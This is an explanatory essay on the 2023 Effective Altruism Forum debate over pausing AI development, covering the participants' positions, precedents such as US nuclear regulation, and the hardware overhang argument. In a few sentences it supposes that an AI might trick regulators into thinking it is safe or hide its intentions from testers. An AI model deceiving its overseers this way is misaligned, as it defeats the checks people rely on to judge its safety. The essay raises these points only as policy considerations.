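# The 2023 AI pause debate: slowdown precedents and hardware overhang

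## The September 2023 debate and what its participants meant by a pause

In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement focused on how to do the most good with limited time and money, hosted a written debate on whether to push for a pause in AI development. All the participants thought advanced AI was dangerous, and many thought it might lead to human extinction, but they disagreed about whether a pause would help. Much of the disagreement arose because they used "pause" to mean anything from a six-month wait to a worldwide ban lasting decades.

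### The open letter and the debate

The debate grew out of *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The institute asked all AI labs to stop immediately, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released about a week earlier. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. If the labs did not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Labs and outside experts were to use the pause to write shared safety rules, and other AI research could continue. Nearly 32,000 people eventually signed the letter.

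Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter did not explain how anyone would verify compliance. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute conceded that the governance work it wanted would take longer than six months, but hoped that a pause would help build the political will for it.

Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement, then invited eleven people to debate a pause. Three essays appeared on 16 September and the rest followed at roughly one a day until 25 September, with readers and fellow contributors commenting underneath. The EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* lists posts by nine of the eleven. The letter's six months ran out during the debate, on 22 September, and the institute marked the date with *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). In October the blogger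 Scott Alexander summarised the essays in *Pause For Thought* (2023) on his site Astral Codex Ten. He complained that there was little actual debate and that most participants posted a manifesto and left. The categories below come from his summary.

### What a pause would restrict

The participants roughly agreed on how a pause would work. As Alexander describes it, participating governments would ban "frontier" models, for example those trained with more computation than GPT-4. They would leave smaller models alone or put them under a regulator, track high-performance chips within their borders, and refuse to export such chips to countries that did not take part.

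The cap would apply to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs while training a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The Future of Life Institute justified this choice in its FAQ by saying that most researchers consider compute a good proxy for how powerful a model is. How well a cap remains effective depends on two other quantities, price-performance and algorithmic progress. Price-performance is the computing power a fixed sum of money buys, which rises as chips improve. Algorithmic progress means improvements in method that achieve the same ability with less compute.

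A hypothetical example shows the difference. Suppose training a model of a given ability takes 10^24 FLOP and a dollar buys 10^17 FLOP, so the run costs $10 million. If price-performance doubles, the same run costs $5 million. If better methods then halve the compute required, the run takes 5 × 10^23 FLOP and costs $2.5 million. A legal cap just below 10^24 FLOP would block this model at first. It would still block it after chips got cheaper, because the cap limits operations, not spending, although more people could then afford to break the law. Once the methods improved, the model could be trained within the cap.

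Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the most pessimistic organisations in the field, wanted to keep open the option of lowering the compute threshold later. In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* (2023), he warned that a level of compute that is very likely safe today might not be safe tomorrow.

### Five positions

Alexander's "simple pause" is the letter's proposal to stop now and resume in six months or perhaps somewhat later. Many of the participants had signed the letter, yet the organisers could not find anyone to argue for this proposal. Alexander attributes this to the proposal being a watered-down compromise, which people signed to show support for one or another of the positions behind it.

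The objections were mostly practical. Many expected the labs to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run, in which case the ban would not delay it. Critics also argued that chips would keep improving during the pause, so AI might leap forward when it ended (the hardware overhang argument), and that labs and countries that ignored the pause would gain on those that observed it. David Manheim, a researcher at the organisation ALTER, argued in a comment on Bensinger's essay that a company confident of resuming in six months will keep building infrastructure and preparing data, while one that doubts a regulator will ever approve its next model has a reason to hold back, since the investment might be wasted.

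The people who came closest to defending a temporary pause wanted far more. Eliezer Yudkowsky, perhaps the best-known advocate of halting AI, wrote in TIME in March 2023 that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but he did not sign the letter calling for one because he thought it was too little. Bensinger likewise called a voluntary, temporary halt an obviously good idea that did not go far enough. He argued that even if a two-year pause delayed dangerous AI by only six months, that would give people six more months to get governments to step in. Manheim replied, using illustrative figures, that one could reasonably prefer a 50% chance of controlling AI given three ordinary years to a 10% chance given a two-year pause and then a rushed eighteen months. Bensinger disagreed because he thought researchers had no prospect of making superhuman AI safe within three years, however smoothly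 it arrived, so he had little to lose from less smooth progress.

Supporters of a "surgical pause" also wanted a fairly brief pause, but later. Zach Stein-Perlman of the research group AI Impacts set out the reasoning in *How to think about slowing AI* (2023). He argued that the most valuable time for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what their designers intend) is "crunch time", the period shortly before anyone deploys a system that could cause a catastrophe. He thought it would be great if all the leading labs slowed down together during crunch time, but bad if they did so in 2023, because they would use up a lead over their competitors that they would need later. He thought an American moratorium in 2023 would be bad for similar reasons.

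Participants proposed different rules for ending a surgical pause. In Alexander's version, the lead over rivals sets the limit, so if China is two years behind, the West pauses for very slightly less than two years. Stein-Perlman wanted labs to wait until further delay was as risky as going ahead. An anonymous researcher at a major AI lab, whom Alexander places in the same camp, wanted a conditional pause that starts when a model crosses a set threshold in tests for dangerous abilities and stops when its developer can show that the danger will not materialise. These rules could give quite different answers, since a lab might use up its lead without having shown anything about safety. Recognising when to pause is also a problem. Stein-Perlman expected that watching for near-dangerous abilities would give about a year's notice of crunch time, but a commenter, Greg Colbourn, replied that crunch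 time had already begun.

Manheim and Thomas Larsen of the Center for AI Policy belong to the "regulatory pause" camp. In *What's in a Pause?* (2023), Manheim called a six-month halt a distraction, though one that had usefully widened the range of policies people were willing to discuss. He proposed instead that every country immediately pass a law that would take effect in 2025. The law would ban training or deploying any system larger than GPT-4 without review by an international body with the power to refuse. Safety experts would help run the regime and would relax the rules for a given type of system once they agreed that it was safe.

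Manheim's proposed pause could last longer than Alexander's summary suggests. Alexander describes it as lasting only until the regulator exists, but Manheim calls the moratorium on each dangerous type of model "indefinite", and under his plan a working regulator could keep refusing permission for as long as evidence of safety was missing. Alexander recognizes this possibility. He argues for the regulatory pause on the grounds that regulators predictably block good things along with bad ones, and he cites American nuclear power as an example. Someone who fears extinction might accept losing some of the good things.

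Bensinger argued for the "total stop". He wanted governments to enforce a global pause of several decades, beginning as soon as they could agree on one and ending when researchers had developed AI methods they understood well enough to trust. Alexander also counts the total stop as the background to the essay by Holly Elmore, an activist who was then leading protests outside Meta's San Francisco office. Alexander doubted that such a stop could be permanent, because better methods and chips would eventually let people train dangerous systems on laptops, and governments would then have to restrict ordinary computers or give up. He could still imagine it delaying such systems by a few decades.

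Nora Belrose of the AI research group EleutherAI argued against a pause in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She gave three main reasons. Alignment researchers learn by testing ideas on capable models, and a pause would confine them to GPT-4 or weaker. Hardware would accumulate during the pause, making a sudden jump in ability more likely. Research would also move underground or to countries with looser rules.

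Two other contributors were sceptical, though the label does not fit them well. Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, thought a brief pause would be much less harmful than an indefinite one. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), he worried that campaigning for a generic pause would make an indefinite one more likely. He was willing to consider licensing. Quintin Pope of Oregon State University was mainly concerned that AI could concentrate power in a few hands, and judged regulation by whether it would make that worse.

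### The quarrel over what anyone had proposed

In the comments under Belrose's essay, Manheim complained that she had attacked a straw man, a temporary measure adopted by some countries that then expires and lets everyone rush ahead. He had proposed restrictions that would hold while countries negotiated a stronger international regime. He agreed that a temporary stop followed by the removal of all limits would make a sudden jump more likely, but said nobody was advocating it.

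Belrose answered that a stop-gap is temporary by definition, and that calling a national pause a step towards a global one does not make the global one happen. Her essay had addressed both cases. It distinguishes the ideal pause, which an advocate would impose on the world by magic, from the realistic pause that existing governments would probably adopt, and most of its predictions concern the realistic one. After the complaints, she added a note at the top explaining that her opposition was "disjunctive", meaning that she thought a global pause very unlikely and would also oppose one if it happened, because the institutions needed to enforce it would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny. In the comments she put that risk at 30–40% if enforcement worked, against a 1–2% risk of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI. Manheim objected that "worked" was too broad, because it could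 describe anything from an ordinary treaty with mutual inspections to a world body with its own army.

Manheim was right that much of Belrose's essay attacks a policy he did not support, but her question still applies to his own plan. If a handful of Western countries had passed his law and the international body had never come into existence, those countries would have banned larger models while everyone else carried on. That is close to the partial pause that Belrose expected and feared. How likely this outcome was depended on diplomacy, and the two had different forecasts. In reflections that Alexander quotes, Manheim wrote that the terms used in the wider debate had misled people and that many opponents were arguing against something supporters did not want, but also that Belrose had convinced him that most of the differences were about predictions and not about values.

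### Alexander's verdict, and a dialogue from 2026

Alexander ended up willing to consider either a regulatory or a surgical pause, with a strong one if its proponents could secure agreement among several countries and otherwise a weaker one designed not to let hostile countries get ahead. He did not entirely trust the government to handle it well. He also wanted to limit the delay, because although he gave AI about a 20% chance of destroying the world, he thought a world that never got AI had a better-than-even chance of catastrophe or serious decline within a century. Those estimates favour short, carefully designed pauses over long ones. He argued that the prediction that China will refuse is no reason not to ask, since a government can open negotiations and sign only if enough others do.

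In an email he published, Elmore objected that he had taken the distinction between a "mere" pause and a regulatory one from opponents of a pause. She wrote that most people campaigning for a pause wanted a long one, during which alignment research might succeed or regulators might put effective rules in place.

The Future of Life Institute later dropped the fixed term as well. In September 2025 it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only with strong public support and broad scientific consensus that the work could be done safely. Confusion over who would pause persisted. Alexander mocked it in *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (March 2026), a dialogue in which a supporter proposes that America and China negotiate a mutual, verifiable pause and an opponent repeatedly replies that a unilateral pause would hand victory to China. The supporter suggests better objections,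 such as that China might refuse, or sign and then cheat, or that the lost benefits of AI might be too great, but the opponent takes up none of them.

Alexander wrote both parts, so the dialogue doesn't show how common the mistake is. It quotes the campaign group PauseAI, Yudkowsky and the protest speaker David Krueger, all of whom ask for an international halt rather than for America to stop alone. To answer them, an opponent has to argue, as Belrose did, that an international halt will not happen or would be bad if it did.

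Participants also disagreed about two matters of fact that clearer terms would not have settled. The first was whether past restrictions on other technologies by governments or scientists had worked, how long they had lasted, and what their downsides were. The second was whether a pause in training larger models would delay progress or, because chips would keep improving, lead to a sudden jump when it ended.

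## Nuclear power and other restricted technologies as precedents

Alexander's case for a regulatory pause partly assumes that regulators will be overcautious. His main example in *Pause For Thought* was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has licensed American reactors since 1975. He also cited the Food and Drug Administration, whose delays he blamed for hundreds of thousands of deaths, and San Francisco's housing regulators, who approve almost no new homes. If AI regulators behaved like these, progress would slow by orders of magnitude or stop, but the systems they approved would be safe. Unlike a reactor or an apartment block, however, an AI might trick its regulators into thinking it is safe, or be dangerous even inside a test environment, and Alexander noted that this reasoning breaks down in either case.

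### The NRC's record

Alexander made two inaccurate claims about the NRC: that the United States has had no major nuclear accident since the agency was created, and that the agency achieved this by preventing anyone from building a nuclear plant between 1975 and 2023.

The Three Mile Island Unit 2 reactor in Pennsylvania partially melted down on 28 March 1979, four years after the NRC began work. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* calls this the most serious accident in US commercial nuclear power history, though the small releases of radiation had no detectable health effects. Alexander's claim therefore holds only if an accident has to hurt people to count as "major".

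The second claim is less accurate. The NRC's *Commercial Nuclear Power Plant Licensing History 1955–2024* lists 69 full-power operating licences between 1975 and 2015. The number of operable reactors roughly doubled, from 55 at the end of 1974 to a peak of 112 in 1990. Utilities had begun many of these reactors under the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, but the NRC also issued 48 construction permits from 1975 to 1979. It issued no more permits of that type up to September 2024.

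In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (October 2023), Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, dated the gap more carefully, from the start of construction at the Shearon Harris plant in 1978 to the completion of Vogtle Unit 3 in Georgia in 2023. He conceded that even this was not quite fair, because work on Vogtle 3 started in 2013 and the Tennessee Valley Authority had meanwhile finished another reactor, Watts Bar 2. The authority had begun that reactor in the early 1970s, abandoned it in 1985 and resumed work in 2007. The US Energy Information Administration's *First new U.S. nuclear reactor in almost two decades* (2016) reports that it was connected to the grid in June 2016.

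For about 35 years, no American utility started a reactor that it went on to finish. But the halt came slowly, because utilities kept working on reactors they had already begun, and the fleet grew for the NRC's first fifteen years. This precedent therefore gives little reason to expect that a similar agency would stop dangerous AI quickly.

### How the regulatory ratchet works

Heninger blames the halt on a regulatory ratchet, meaning that officials add rules more easily than they repeal them. As he explains in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, legislators and regulators respond to an accident or a scare with new rules because responding to problems is their job. When the scare passes, they can repeal the rules but have much less reason to, and few laws expire automatically.

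The rules then change who has influence. The coalition that won the restriction now has the advantage of defending the status quo, while the industry has lost business because of it and has less money for lobbying. The next rule therefore meets weaker resistance. Eventually building becomes uneconomical, even though nobody voted for a ban.

Three Mile Island fits the first step well. After the accident, the NRC tightened its oversight and changed its rules on emergency planning, operator training and radiation protection, among other things. Critics of the agency also point to the principle that operators must keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable". What is reasonable depends partly on what a plant can afford, so these critics argue that any saving elsewhere becomes a reason to spend more on safety, and nuclear power can never become cheap. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra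 and Khlaaf, 2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, defends the principle.

### Why American reactors became so expensive

Regulation was one of several causes of the cancellations, and its share is hard to estimate. Utilities had ordered 259 reactors and cancelled 124 of them by 2003, according to the EIA's *Annual Energy Review 2003*. Some of the cancelled reactors would have gone unbuilt under any regulator. Utilities had placed many of the orders expecting electricity demand to keep growing as fast as it had in the 1960s, but it grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis. High interest rates also made it expensive to borrow for a project that would earn nothing for a decade.

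In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (2020), Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as the supervision of labour, rather than to reactor hardware. They also found that safety rules explained only part of the increase in the cost of containment buildings. These findings don't fully separate the effects of regulation from those of bad management, because a rule that changes during construction also creates work for supervisors.

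Recent projects suggest that permission to build is not enough. Between 2012 and 2018, the NRC issued 14 combined licences, which cover both construction and operation. Only two of the reactors they covered, Vogtle 3 and 4, were operating by 2024, and six of the licences had been terminated. Daily Energy Insider's *Georgia launches first new nuclear reactor in United States since 2016* cites an EIA estimate that the Vogtle project cost more than $30 billion, compared with the $14 billion its owners had expected. Unit 3 started up seven years late. A commenter on Barnett's essay blamed such overruns mainly on project management, and pointed out that the industry was betting on small factory-made reactors to cut costs rather than spending most of its money fighting regulation.

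The NRC tightened its rules on an industry whose customers were already losing interest. Demand for AI companies' products has grown rapidly, so the same amount of regulation would probably slow them less.

### Whether the ratchet has begun to turn back

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directs the NRC to license reactors faster. The agency has since issued many proposals, including a 553-page licensing rule in the summer of 2026 (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*) and a further proposal in September on both licensing and oversight.

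Fewer changes are final. In October 2026 the NRC completed a rule that Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes as the first major change to its reactor regulations under the order. Companies may now support an application with test data from reactors that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has demonstrated, but must still meet all NRC safety requirements. In November the agency announced that its independent committee of safety experts would focus on novel designs and significant safety issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

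None of this had yet produced a wave of new reactors. As of March 2026, the newest U.S. reactor was Vogtle 4, which entered service in April 2024, and the average age of the fleet was about 44 years, according to the EIA's *How old are U.S. nuclear power plants*. Companies are also reviving closed plants. Constellation Energy plans to reopen the Three Mile Island reactor that did not melt down and sell the electricity to Microsoft.

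Nuclear regulation has begun to loosen, at least on paper, some 46 years after the accident, and AI is part of the reason. Jamison (2026), in *America's AI Future Rests on Nuclear Power*, describes large technology companies embracing nuclear power because their data centres need so much electricity. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* objects that the government is using an arms race with China as a pretext for discarding safety thresholds. Regardless of who is right about reactor safety, commercial demand and rivalry with China have helped to loosen rules that had lasted for decades, and an AI pause would face both pressures from the start.

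### Moratoria that ended and moratoria that lasted

Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* sorts a wider set of moratoria into those that soon ended and those that became indefinite bans. The first group contains the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and the 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. It also contains the FDA's 2013 partial moratorium on genetic screening. The second group contains bans on human cloning and on editing the human germline (making genetic changes that children inherit), along with the 1958 halt to nuclear tests that led to a treaty in 1963.

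Heninger reads the recombinant DNA case differently. Scientists ended the moratorium at the Asilomar Conference in 1975, but they replaced it with strict guidelines and kept some experiments prohibited. Regulators have since relaxed some of the guidelines, but Heninger notes that the rules remain stricter than before 1974. He overstates the original ban by describing it as covering all recombinant DNA experiments. According to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, Paul Berg and ten other leading researchers had called for a voluntary pause only on experiments they considered high-risk.

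Both readings fit the facts, since the moratorium ended but some restrictions remained. The moratorium is also the most encouraging precedent for a regulatory pause, because a large biotechnology industry grew up under the rules that followed. But in 1974 a handful of scientists could speak for most of the field, and they were not asking companies to give up billions of dollars in revenue.

Barnett's best-known example of a temporary measure that became permanent is Germany's moratorium on nuclear energy. The government announced it for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and it turned into a plan to close every plant. The example is a little weaker than it looks, because Germany had already legislated a phase-out in 2002 and had extended the lives of its reactors only the year before Fukushima. The moratorium returned the country to a policy that already had strong support.

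Barnett thought an indefinite AI pause could come about in three ways. Governments could write one into law, keep extending a temporary one as Germany did, or regulate so strictly that the effect was the same, as with American nuclear power. He put the chance at 10–50% that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay advanced AI by more than ten years compared with minimal regulation. By advanced AI he meant systems that can cheaply do nearly all human intellectual work. He expected governments to extend a pause by default because nobody knows how to prove that an AI is not hiding its intentions, and because officials might fear that lifting the pause could cause a sudden jump in AI ability.

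One commenter thought the chance was zero because ten governments would have to agree. If each had a 20% chance of agreeing, the chance that all ten would is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. Another commenter replied that the decisions are not independent, because every government sees the same evidence about whether AI is hard to control. That objection is right. Barnett's definition also doesn't require unanimous agreement, since restrictions in the few countries that lead the field might cause a ten-year delay. Manheim wrote after the debate that Barnett had mostly convinced him that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade.

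### Monroe's challenge

In the comments under Belrose's essay, Gerald Monroe argued that Manheim's proposal had no precedent. He said that nobody in the last 150 years had effectively banned any "very powerful, short term useful, profitable or military technologies", and offered to bet up to $1,000 that Manheim could not find a counterexample. Manheim named chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and human cloning, but admitted that neither was exactly what Monroe had in mind. Manheim had already cited the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a partial success.

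CFCs were useful and profitable, and manufacturers used them in refrigerators and aerosols until governments agreed to phase them out because they destroy the ozone layer. But companies could replace them with other chemicals at some extra cost. A company that wants the most capable AI has no such substitute, although smaller models might be enough for many purposes.

Human cloning differs from AI in important ways. Barnett pointed out to another commenter that several well-funded companies are trying to build human-level AI, and he doubted that cloning ever had similar backing. He estimated that cloning one person might cost tens of millions of dollars, and that the benefits would be small and slow to arrive. An AI developer, by contrast, can copy a trained system immediately. Many people also find cloning disgusting, but few feel that way about chatbots.

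Nuclear weapons are the most relevant case, because they gave their owners a large military advantage. Monroe had the stronger argument here. The Non-Proliferation Treaty limited how many countries have the bomb, but the great powers already had large arsenals when they signed it, and they kept them. Heninger counts about ten nuclear-armed countries, far fewer than could have built weapons. This suggests that a few leading countries might be able to keep powerful AI from others. It is much weaker evidence about whether those countries would stop developing it themselves.

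Manheim later conceded that Monroe's use of the nuclear analogy had convinced him a full moratorium would be harder to get than he had argued. He still disagreed with Monroe that one would require a series of extremely improbable events, because he expected governments to want to preserve the status quo. Manheim had also reminded Monroe that his own plan fell short of a complete ban.

Heninger's own list of restricted technologies is longer and includes geoengineering and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers. He acknowledges that one of his examples, biological weapons, counts against him, because the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them and went on developing them. A reader complained that he had left out bans that failed, and suggested that these tend to involve things people can make cheaply and in secret. By that standard, AI currently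 looks more like nuclear power, because training the largest models takes enormous data centres, but that might change.

### Would a lasting ban need a police state?

Barnett and Belrose both expected that it would. Barnett compared breaking an AI ban to being a tax haven. Governments would all benefit from agreeing on a minimum tax on capital, but tax havens persist because a country can attract money by undercutting the others. Barnett thought breaking an AI ban would be far more profitable, since a country with human-level AI could become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade.

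Barnett also argued that enforcement would get harder every year. The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945, so if a ban made hardware ten times as expensive, ordinary progress would bring the price back down in about seven to ten years. Better methods would reduce the cost further. He cited an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in computer vision had been halving every nine months. To stop progress in methods, governments would have to police what researchers say to one another. He concluded that sustaining a pause for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, though he said he was uncertain. Belrose's estimate of a 30–40% chance of tyranny if a global pause worked rests on similar reasoning.

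Commenters objected that a ban that made chips ten times as expensive would also destroy much of the market that pays for better chips, so prices might not fall on schedule. They also argued that people facing a choice between a police state and ending the pause would almost certainly end the pause. Alexander similarly called the worry about world dictatorship silly. Global treaties usually fail because countries do not sign them or because they do not work, and he thought voters would turn against a ban once it interfered with their laptops.

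The tax haven comparison also assumes that governments expect to gain by breaking the ban. A government that believed advanced AI would escape its control would have less reason to build it. Roussel and colleagues formalise this idea in a 2026 paper, and argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *The Selfish Moratorium* summarises the paper. Barnett had answered an earlier version of the argument by noting that countries keep burning fossil fuels despite acknowledging the risks, and that a single defector is enough to break a ban.

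Heninger answered with the history of nuclear power. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission projected that nuclear power would supply 55.8% of American electricity by 2000, but its share has stayed at about 20% since the late 1980s. Reactor construction stalled because an ordinary agency made reactors uneconomical, and the rest of the economy kept growing. Someone who learned in 1978 that construction was about to stall might have guessed that the cause would be a nuclear war or an Orwellian government.

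Heninger also doubted that research would move to countries with looser rules. He argued that innovation tends to happen in a few places with the right mix of talent, capital and law, and that when regulation destroys one of these clusters, it usually does not reappear elsewhere. He noted that countries still building reactors were using designs from before 1970, which is his best evidence that American rules slowed the technology worldwide. But those rules did not stop other countries from building reactors and did not need to, whereas an AI ban would have to prevent development abroad. Barnett wrote in an email to Alexander that banning AI in the United States achieves little if someone can train it in Switzerland.

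Heninger accepted that AI might differ from earlier restricted technologies. Researchers can do much of the work remotely, anyone can copy a finished system as software, and in simple economic models whoever adopts it gains a huge advantage. But he argued that the United States often enforces its laws abroad, that politicians cannot easily tell the promises made for AI from the usual hype, and that only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages of the chip supply chain. He also expected algorithmic progress to slow dramatically during a long pause as money and talent left the field. His point about hype has weakened the most, since AI now earns its developers tens of billions of dollars a year.

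### The risks of a future without AI

Alexander put the risk from AI at about 20% and the chance that a century without AI would end badly at more than 50%. His reasons included engineered pandemics, stagnation, falling birth rates and rising authoritarianism. Heninger thought Alexander was making the same mistake as Heninger's imaginary observer in 1978. He agreed that these problems were real but thought none of them came close to a 50% chance of death or dystopia. He cited the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the existential risk from pandemics at about one in thirty over the next century.

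Ord's figure covers only catastrophes that permanently ruin humanity's future, while Alexander's 50% also includes a long decline from which a country might recover. That makes Alexander's figure easier to believe but a weaker reason to accept a 20% risk of extinction. Alexander said he was not arguing for speeding up AI merely because 20% is smaller than 50%. One reader of Heninger's essay added that people who now predicted collapse without AI had rarely done so a few years earlier, when they expected AI to take much longer.

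However, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), an earlier case study of nuclear power, estimated that some countries lose billions or tens of billions of dollars and thousands or tens of thousands of lives a year by resisting the technology. If AI would bring the cures and wealth that Barnett expects, a pause of the same length would sacrifice far more money and lives.

Barnett and Heninger disagree less about the next fifty years than they seem to. Barnett allowed that a ratchet within existing institutions might hold AI back for about that long. Heninger acknowledged that most of his evidence comes from pauses of roughly fifty years. He thought this evidence was useful for judging a pause of a hundred years, but not one of a thousand. Over periods that long, he doubted that a police state would last better than ordinary regulation, because each new generation would have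 to be persuaded that either was worth keeping.

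## How a pause could create a hardware overhang

The hardware overhang argument is about what happens when a restriction on AI ends, while nuclear power and the other precedents are relevant to whether governments could impose one and for how long.

### From a pause to a sudden jump

In the 2023 debate, Belrose argued that if governments stopped training runs above some threshold, chip designers would keep improving hardware. The pause proposed in the open letter didn't cover hardware research, and Belrose thought governments would find that research much harder to stop, because the same chips go into consumer electronics and scientific computers. A given budget would therefore buy more computing power each year, while the largest permitted model stayed the same size. When the pause ended, developers would use the extra computing power at once, and AI capability would jump. Researchers would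 then have less time to find and correct faults in the new systems.

Belrose attributed almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI to jumps of this kind. If progress is gradual, each system is only modestly more powerful than the last, and researchers can use well-tested older models to help check the new one. After a large jump, the new model may be too capable for either the researchers or the older models to check. Many pessimists about AI agree with her on this point but disagree about whether a pause would cause such a jump.

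"Overhang" can also mean the gap between the thousands of chips needed to train a model and the few needed to run it, better methods that nobody has yet used in a large training run, or finished models that a developer is holding back.

### How large the stored gain would be

Belrose assumed that price-performance would keep doubling every 2.5 years, as it did between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing power after ten years (four doublings) and 256 times as much after twenty (eight doublings). But a six-month pause, like the one proposed in the open letter, is only a fifth of a doubling period, so better chips alone would add about 15% (2^0.2 ≈ 1.15).

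The estimate for a six-month pause is larger when it is based on the growth of training compute. Epoch AI, Barnett's institute, estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train frontier models had been growing by a factor of four to five each year. If that rate still holds, compute grows by the square root of that factor in six months, so developers could train a model with 2 to 2.2 times as much compute as before the pause.

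The two answers differ because price-performance measures only what a fixed budget can buy. Training compute has also grown because companies spend more on each run and manufacturers produce more chips. The higher figure suits a short pause because, as Manheim argued, a company that expects to resume in six months will keep building. It makes no sense for a long pause, because compute growing fourfold a year would multiply about a million times in ten years, and nobody would pay for that much hardware without being allowed to train on it.

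Even a 16-fold increase in training compute is only what developers normally add in about two years, at the rate Epoch estimated. Epoch also estimated that GPT-4 took roughly 70 times as much training compute as GPT-3. Elsewhere in her essay, Belrose argued that sudden jumps are unlikely by default because returns to extra compute diminish fairly sharply. The same diminishing returns would apply to compute released after a pause, which weakens her argument about the overhang.

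Better methods could add more to an overhang than better chips. Barnett cited computer vision, where the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved every nine months. At that rate, efficiency would rise by about 59% in six months and about 10,000-fold in ten years, though the ten-year figure assumes that researchers could keep up the pace without testing their ideas on larger models.

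### When an overhang matters

Zach Stein-Perlman writes in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* that a cap on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if the cap ends suddenly or developers evade it, and only if progress can then catch up to roughly where it would have been.

A cap could end suddenly if it expires on a fixed date, a court strikes it down, or a government repeals it in alarm at a rival's progress. Evasion also becomes easier over time, because a training run of a given size takes up a smaller share of the world's computing power each year and is harder to spot. Stein-Perlman therefore preferred safety audits of training runs, or a ceiling that rises gradually, to a ceiling that simply ends. The regulatory ratchet makes sudden repeal less likely, but it doesn't stop a court from striking down the cap or make evasion harder.

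It is harder to judge whether progress can catch up. Suppose every developer stops for two years. On the catch-up model, AI soon reaches the level it would have reached without the pause. On the delay model, progress resumes at its old rate and stays two years behind. Stein-Perlman thought the truth was somewhere in between, but did not know where.

Whether developers would fully catch up after a pause depends partly on how much they learn from each increase in training scale. Stein-Perlman argued that a training run of 10^28 FLOP would go better for a team that had completed one of 10^27 FLOP the year before. During a pause, developers also miss out on the revenue, investment and recruits that each new model brings, and on the model's help with research. All these losses make full catch-up less likely.

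Whether a company would lose its lead by pausing alone also depends on the model, since under the delay model it never makes up the lost time. Under the catch-up model it can recover its position when it resumes, but only by making the sudden jump that Belrose feared. A critic who raises both objections to the same pause therefore has to weaken at least one of them.

### Lifting a pause gradually

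Belrose accepted that ending a pause gradually would reduce the jump, but said it could not remove the problem, because the hardware legally available for training would still grow faster than without one. She also doubted that governments would manage a careful phase-out.

A simple formula, which is our own illustration and doesn't come from the debate, shows how much the schedule for lifting a pause matters. Suppose a pause lasts P years, governments lift it over L years, and developers recover a share c of the lost progress during those L years. They then make L + cP years' worth of normal progress in L years, which is (1 + cP/L) times the normal rate. The share c is 0 in the delay model and 1 in the catch-up model.

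If governments lifted a two-year pause over four years, and AI recovered half the lost progress in that time, it would advance at 1 + (0.5 × 2)/4, or 1.25 times its normal rate, and end up one year behind where it would have been without the pause. If they lifted the same pause over three months, with the same recovery, the rate during those months would be five times normal.

Suppose AI becomes dangerous after four more years of normal progress. With the pause and the four-year phase-out, reaching that point takes two years plus 4/1.25, or 5.2 years. People gain more than a year to prepare, but the last year's worth of progress before the danger takes about ten months instead of twelve. Whether the pause is worthwhile depends on how much more useful the final months are than earlier ones. Stein-Perlman argues for a surgical pause on the grounds that they are more useful, since researchers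 would then have more powerful models to study and a clearer idea of what they faced.

### Would chips keep improving, and would the gap ever close?

A pause might slow hardware progress, which the argument assumes would continue at its old rate. AI developers are major customers for advanced chips. If they could no longer train larger models, they might buy fewer chips, leaving manufacturers with less money for new factories and designs. If price-performance doubled every five years instead of every 2.5, it would grow 4-fold over ten years instead of 16-fold.

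This objection is much stronger against a long pause than a short one. Chip companies plan years ahead, so a six-month pause would give them little reason to change course. Even in a long pause, developers would need chips to run their existing models. Belrose pointed out that better hardware would improve those models too, because developers could spend less to have a model draft several answers, compare them and check its work. Developers would therefore use some of the stored computing power before the pause ended.

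Supporters of a pause can also reply that developers might never get to use the overhang. If governments hold AI just below the dangerous level and the restriction lasts, it doesn't matter what developers could do without it. But a single failure of the restriction would do more harm as the gap grows between what developers are allowed to do and what they could do. The surgical pause is especially vulnerable to such a failure because it deliberately stops AI close to the dangerous level. In the example of a pause lifted over three months, progress ran at five times its normal rate. If the dangerous level were six months of normal progress away, developers would reach it about five weeks after the lifting began.

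Fear of a jump in capabilities could also prolong a pause, as Barnett argued in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. The longer the pause lasts, the larger the jump officials would expect, so they may lift it only very slowly. If he is right, officials become less likely to choose a sudden end as the danger of one grows. This makes Belrose's scenario less probable, but the result would be the long ban that Barnett wanted to avoid.

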